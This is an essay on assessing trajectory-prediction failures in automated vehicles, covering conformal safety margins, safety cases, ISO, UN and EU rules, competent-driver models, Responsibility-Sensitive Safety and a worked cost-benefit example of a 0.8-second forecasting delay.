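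In the left-turn example, this monitor would not gain much time. It relies partly on the time to a collision if everyone keeps their present speed, which reveals a conflict about 0.4 seconds after the car sets off. By then, a new forecast might show it too. The monitor is more useful when each new forecast repeats the same mistake. In Tempe, comparing each of Uber's forecasts with the pedestrian's next position would probably have revealed the error seconds before the crash. The monitor would have needed its own record of her past positions, since Uber's software kept discarding them.

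### Setting a safety margin from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a margin around its next forecast. The method works with any predictor and doesn't require its probabilities to be accurate. From K past errors and an accepted failure rate δ, the margin is

$$C=\text{the }\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil\text{-th smallest of the }K\text{ errors}$$

Suppose a team records 19 cars waiting to turn left and measures how far each one is from its forecast position after 1.2 seconds. Seventeen errors are 0.3 metres or less, one is 0.5 metres, and one is 1.4 metres because the driver pulled out. If the team accepts a failure rate of 10%, the margin is the 18th smallest error, 0.5 metres. If the next car comes from the same traffic, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest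 18.

The ego vehicle has 0.9 metres free beside the waiting car, so it drives on. If the team accepts a failure rate of only 5%, the margin becomes the largest error, 1.4 metres, and the ego vehicle has to slow down for every waiting car. Lower failure rates also require more data, because the team needs at least 1/δ − 1 recordings for a failure rate of δ. That is 99 recordings for 1% and 9,999 for 0.01%.

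The promised 90% is an average over all cars. In the left-turn experiment, 95% of the target vehicles were standing still, so a margin could reach 90% even if it failed for every car that was turning.

The guarantee also requires that past and future errors come from the same traffic. If the vehicle moves to a city where 30% of waiting drivers creep more than 0.5 metres beyond their forecast positions, a margin of 0.5 metres holds in only 70% of cases. The margin guarantees nothing against an adversary, who chooses a motion that exceeds it. The forecast errors in the concealed collisions of the left-turn experiment would have exceeded most margins based on the recorded drives.

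A safety margin calculated from recorded traffic can become invalid once the vehicle uses it, because other drivers may respond to a car that always leaves more room and no longer behave as they did in the recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses this by alternating between driving with the current margins and recalculating them from the new data until the margins settle.

Robust conformal prediction adds an allowance for changed traffic. In the simplest case, if no error grows by more than r metres, the new margin is C + r. The 0.5-metre margin in the example could grow by just under 0.4 metres before the ego vehicle had to slow down for every waiting car. But Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *When Environments Shift* that r cannot be determined without some prior knowledge of the new traffic.

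The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other vehicles and ten versions of the traffic, increasingly different from the original. The ego vehicle measured how fast the others drifted sideways. A generative model then produced artificial forecasting errors typical of that drift, and the program computed the margin from these errors. The target was 90%.

A vehicle that planned only once, using a fixed margin based on the original traffic, collided often. Replanning prevented many of these collisions, even where the margins no longer held. The vehicle with robust margins met the 90% target in all ten versions and hardly ever collided. Rahaman and colleagues had trained the generative model on five of the ten versions, and the other five lay between or close to them. The trial therefore covers moderate changes of a known kind, not unanticipated behaviour.

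The computation is also slow. Planning took 42 milliseconds per step, but generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors raised this to as much as half a second. The simulated vehicle moved in steps of an eighth of a second, and the ego vehicle has only half a second in the left turn.

### How much caution is worth its cost

Assuming the worst about other drivers gained little in the trial by Farid and colleagues. The worst-case alarm caught at most one more harmful failure than the cost monitor and gave about 380 more false alarms. Yadav and Meisen note that fail-safe stops and plans for several possible futures can also make a vehicle too cautious in complex traffic. Needless braking can hurt people too, as the Zoox recall showed.

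How much false alarms matter depends on how the vehicle responds to a warning. The cost monitor's 208 false alarms are almost one per scenario, which would be intolerable if each caused an emergency stop. Slowing slightly is far less disruptive. If the ego vehicle in the left-turn example slows from 46 to 36 km/h over the last 50 metres, it loses about a second. It can brake at 1.5 m/s², a quarter of the deceleration of a hard stop, so a driver behind has time to react.

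Slowing down also leaves more time to correct a wrong forecast. If the waiting car sets off when the ego vehicle is 20 metres away, the ego vehicle has to start braking within 0.5 seconds at 46 km/h, or within 1.2 seconds at 36 km/h. If the car sets off when the ego vehicle is 15 metres away, the time rises from 0.1 to 0.7 seconds, enough for three new forecasts at five per second. None of the defences above has been shown to add as much time before braking must start.

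## How a safety assessment can use this evidence

A safety assessment must show that a driving system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather its manufacturer designed it for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service.

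None of the main standards and regulations sets a limit on forecasting errors, so an assessment treats a missed collision as evidence of a hazard. The assessor has to ask whether a real car could drive the way the scenario requires, whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision, how often such a collision would happen and how badly it would hurt people.

### The safety case

Manufacturers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A broad claim, such as "the vehicle copes safely with oncoming cars that turn left", depends on narrower ones, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

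| Claim | Useful evidence | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer has looked for ways to miss a turning car | Optimisation searches, recall reports, near misses | A low displacement error |
| The vehicle brakes in time when a car pulls out | Closed-loop simulation and track tests | One forecast scored on a recording |
| Drivers rarely pull out that late | Counts from the streets where the vehicle will drive | The share of altered drives that collide |
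| The vehicle seldom brakes needlessly | Closed-loop tests with cars that creep and stop | A low number of missed collisions |
| The system injures fewer people than human drivers do | Crash rates of the fleet | Crash rates from simulated traffic |

The first claim is the hardest to check, because a search that finds nothing may be a poor search. An assessor could plant a known fault, for example by delaying every forecast by half a second, and see whether the search finds it.

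### What standards and regulations require on prediction

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard that best fits missed collisions. It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which can occur when no component is broken, as when a predictor runs as designed but wrongly forecasts that a turning car will wait. Manufacturers have to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including ones they don't yet know about, which is what an optimisation search does. The standard applies to prediction but sets no measure or limit for forecasts. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025.

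ISO 34502, also published in 2022, describes how to test a driving system in systematically chosen scenarios. It sorts the causes of danger into disturbances of perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. A car that cuts in is a traffic disturbance, so the standard includes a test of the system's response to it but no separate test of the forecast. The standard applies only to limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover the left turn.

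UL 4600, a voluntary 2020 American standard for safety cases, is the most explicit of these documents. Its section on prediction requires a manufacturer that follows the standard to argue that its forecasts are good enough, but the manufacturer chooses the measure and threshold.

The United Nations produced two closely related texts in 2026. Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. That regulation takes effect only in countries that write it into national law, and Sidley considers the United States almost certain not to do so. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties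 object within six months.

According to Sidley, the draft global regulation required that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision", but set no numerical performance limits. It also required a safety case, credible simulation tools and monitoring after launch. A manufacturer may well need evidence on prediction to make that case, but the requirements Sidley describes don't single it out. Regulators are still working out how to apply the rules. In October 2026 Japan proposed studying end-to-end systems separately, because they have no visible intermediate steps, which makes crashes hard to explain, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

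The EU rules come closer to a requirement on prediction. They require vehicles to show "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that cross their path or cut in. Authorities judge this by how the vehicle drives, so a vehicle that slows down for every waiting car could pass even with a poor predictor.

The same rules list the data a vehicle must record around a collision, including its position, the software version and the time. The list does not include forecasts, and the recorded time may be off by a second in either direction. That error is large for the left turn, where a car sets off and collides within about 1.6 seconds. An investigator would need the company's own logs to find out whether the forecast was late.

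US federal law does not require a driving system to be approved before it goes on the road. Companies have to report certain crashes and, once they determine that a safety defect exists, notify the regulator, NHTSA, within five working days. Neither duty includes handing over forecasts. In 2026, NHTSA asked to extend crash reporting for three years with lighter requirements. It is also preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

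### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

No vehicle can avoid every collision, so assessors must decide which ones count against it. A common test is whether the collision was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the new global regulation in these terms, and UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver.

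A collision is foreseeable if people who know the area and its traffic could have expected something like it, even if it has never happened before. Under the EU rules, the values used in critical test scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already in databases, so a manufacturer can't dismiss a search result just because no recording contains it. More collisions also become foreseeable with experience. Few engineers may have thought of a pickup towed at an angle before December 2023, but after Waymo's recall every company could have tested for one.

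Whether a collision was preventable depends on the driver one has in mind. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, contains a model of a competent and careful driver with fixed numbers. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. The EU rules use a formula for vehicles that cut in. The automated vehicle has to avoid the collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres inside the lane, is at least

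$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here v_rel is the difference in speed, β the braking deceleration of 6 m/s², ρ a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and τ the 0.3 seconds that the brakes need to reach full force. (For a vehicle with standing passengers, β is only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in.)

Both models can be applied to the earlier example, although neither was written for an oncoming car that turns left. The ego vehicle approaches at 46 km/h, and a car waiting at the edge of the ego vehicle's lane starts to accelerate at 2 m/s². The table shows how far away the ego vehicle must be to be able to stop when the other car starts moving.

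| Driver | Starts braking after the car sets off | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human, UN Regulation No. 157 | 1.15 s | 29 m |
| Automated vehicle, EU cut-in formula | 0.65 s | 24 m |
| Simple constant-speed predictor, full braking at once | 0.4 s | 19 m |

If the car sets off when the ego vehicle is 20 metres away, the modelled human hits it at about 42 km/h. By that standard the collision was not preventable, although a vehicle with even a crude predictor could have prevented it. A human reference driver is therefore a minimum standard. The EU rules partly reflect this by requiring manufacturers to consider the state of the technology as well as careful human driving when they set safety targets.

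The human model may also set too low a standard for human drivers. It reacts only once the danger has begun, while a careful person who sees a car waiting to turn may already have eased off the accelerator. Waymo instead models an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict and whose reaction time depends on how surprising the other vehicle's behaviour is. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, this modelled driver prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system prevented 75%. Such a model includes its own forecast, because surprise depends on what the driver expected.

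Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how they define a competent and careful driver, as long as they explain the choice. It would not rank one approach above another. This makes sense while researchers still disagree about driver models, but two companies could classify the same collision differently. An assessor can guard against this by asking for the result under at least two models.

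### Safe distances that need no learned forecast

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, replaces the forecast with assumptions about what other drivers may reasonably do. One of its principles is that right of way is "given, not taken", so a vehicle with priority must still respond when another driver fails to yield.

A simplified version for the left turn assumes that the waiting driver may accelerate at a for a response time ρ and will then brake at b or harder. From a speed v, the car needs at most this distance to stop:

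$$d=v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

With a = 2 m/s², ρ = 0.5 seconds and b = 4 m/s², a stationary car needs 0.375 metres to start moving and then stop. It is 0.9 metres from the ego vehicle's path, so the ego vehicle may drive on. Once the car has been accelerating for 0.27 seconds, it might no longer be able to stop in time, and the ego vehicle has to brake.

In a system that checks five times a second, the rule triggers at the 0.4-second check, just when the constant-speed forecast first shows the collision, so it gains no time in this example. But its result doesn't depend on training data, so an unusual past movement can't mislead it the way it misleads a neural network. An engineer can also read the rule's assumptions and dispute them one by one.

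The result depends heavily on the values chosen. If the waiting driver is assumed to be able to accelerate at 4 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the stopping distance is one metre, and the ego vehicle has to slow down for every car waiting at the line. Even with the lower value, a car that creeps along the edge of the lane at more than 0.6 m/s triggers braking. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that such models need but does not specify their values.

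RSS also relies on correct perception, so it would not have prevented the Tempe crash if it had received the same track, which treated the object as stationary. For the left turn, RSS is most useful as an independent check on the predictor, because the two fail for different reasons.

### From a missed collision to a decision

Suppose a search finds that a company's predictor takes 0.8 seconds to detect that a waiting car is pulling out, and closed-loop simulation confirms the delay. The ego vehicle is travelling at 46 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s². The fleet and traffic figures below are invented to show the method.

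The assessor first checks whether a real car could drive this way. It could, because accelerating from the line at 2 m/s² is ordinary driving. If the case had required a sideways acceleration of 12 m/s², the assessor would discard it as a driving scenario and then check whether a tracking error could produce the same input.

With the 0.8-second delay, the ego vehicle needs 24 metres to stop, compared with 19 metres if it used a constant-speed predictor. The fault therefore causes an otherwise avoidable crash only if the car sets off when the ego vehicle is between 19 and 24 metres away, a window of 0.4 seconds. In general, the window is as long as the extra delay. At shorter distances, the crash would happen anyway, but the fault makes it worse.

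The frequency depends on how many drivers pull out during that window. If the fleet drives 100 million miles a year and passes a waiting car every 5 miles, it passes 20 million waiting cars a year. If one waiting driver in a million pulls out during the ego vehicle's last two seconds of approach, this happens 20 times a year. If those 20 cases are spread evenly over the two seconds, four of them fall into the 0.4-second window, so the fault causes about four crashes a year. It also raises the impact speed in roughly five other crashes.

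The one-in-a-million rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Even if a company watched a million waiting cars and saw no late departures, it could not rule out a rate of three in a million, which would mean 12 crashes a year.

The four crashes would have impact speeds between zero and 28 km/h. Most people in a modern car would escape serious injury at these speeds, but a motorcyclist making a turn might not. If one crash in five injures someone, the fault adds 0.8 injury crashes a year, which is about 15% of Waymo's current rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

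The system could still pass the EU's criteria. The rules' suggested limit is one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 20 mph, the fleet drives 5 million hours a year, so the limit allows 0.5 deaths a year. If one in a thousand of these crashes is fatal, four crashes a year would use less than 1% of that allowance. Manufacturers also have to show that risk doesn't increase compared with manual driving in each relevant scenario. The system could meet this requirement too, because the human driver modelled in UN Regulation No. 157 would need 29 metres to stop and would do worse.

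The company might therefore argue for accepting the risk. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the UN guidance from the engineering standards body, would support part of this argument, because it treats a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is. But an acceptable average risk is a poor reason to keep a fault that is easy to remove. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the same principle is sensible here.

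One fix is to run a constant-speed forecast beside the learned one and brake if either predicts a collision. This could prevent all four crashes, but the car would also brake for cars that creep forward and then stop. If one waiting car in a thousand does this, the fleet would brake needlessly 20,000 times a year. If one in 10,000 of those stops leads to a rear-end crash, the fix would cause two crashes while preventing four. The company has to measure how often waiting cars creep forward to judge whether the fix is worthwhile. A gentler first response may improve the ratio of crashes prevented to crashes caused.

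Restricting how the fleet drives takes effect sooner. If the fleet slows to 36 km/h when passing a waiting car, each vehicle needs 16 metres to stop instead of 24. This prevents only about two crashes a year, because the vehicle also takes longer to cover each metre, but it makes the other crashes less severe. If each encounter takes one second longer, the restriction delays the fleet's passengers and other traffic by some 5,600 hours in total. Cruise and Zoox both restricted their vehicles in this way until they had updated the software.

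On these numbers, the best decision is to restrict the vehicles' speed at once, test whether the fix causes needless braking, and lift the restriction when the new software passes. Accepting the risk would be reasonable if attentive people watching the same scenes also took 0.8 seconds to notice the car, and if no affordable change made the system faster.

After the release, the company should keep measuring the delay between a car setting off and the first forecast that shows it moving. Regulators are considering more general warning signs. A European Commission study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested several on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes. Time to collision scored 0.832, meaning that when a crash was paired with a normal drive, it indicated more danger in the crash 83% of the time. This measure is useful for monitoring a fleet, but it doesn't isolate late forecasts.

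The published search on Trajectron++ did not measure delay, so an assessor would have to run a closed-loop test before using the search results to make any such estimate.

### Whether hostile driving is a safety or a security problem

Someone could in principle use a manoeuvre found by a search to make a robotaxi crash or brake. Safety engineers and security engineers have different methods for such a case, and the rules don't make clear which group should handle it.

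The argument for using this evidence in a safety assessment is that a car pulling out at 2 m/s² is equally dangerous whatever its driver intends. The predictor cannot observe the motive, and the same fix helps whatever the motive is. The EU rules also require manufacturers to analyse reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road users, which could well include drivers who cut in to see how a robotaxi reacts.

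The argument for treating these failures as a security problem is that an assessor can't estimate how often hostile drivers will attack from how often people make mistakes. In the worked example, one driver in a million pulled out late by accident. Someone who knows about the 0.8-second delay can do it on purpose every time, against any vehicle with the same software. Attackers also adapt when a company fixes one weakness. Security engineers are used to this and ask what an attacker needs to know, what resources the attack takes and what the attacker could gain.

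The existing documents do not fully cover a driver who deliberately swerves in front of a robotaxi. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Cybersecurity rules such as UN Regulation No. 155 deal mainly with unauthorised access to a vehicle's systems and data, and this driver has not gained any such access. A broader guidance document, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, does outline cybersecurity alongside safety.

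Human drivers are also vulnerable to hostile driving, which society relies mostly on the police and the courts to deter. That is a fair reason not to require an automated vehicle to survive every deliberate attack. It is less convincing when many people could easily exploit a weakness without obvious wrongdoing, for example by moving slightly at the line to make every passing robotaxi brake hard.

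The most practical way to divide the work is to have the safety assessment and the security team answer different questions. The safety assessment should cover any manoeuvre that an ordinary driver might make by accident, and take its frequency from real traffic. The security team should assume that somebody knows about the prediction model's weakness, and ask how much harm that person could do across the fleet before the company noticed and changed the software.
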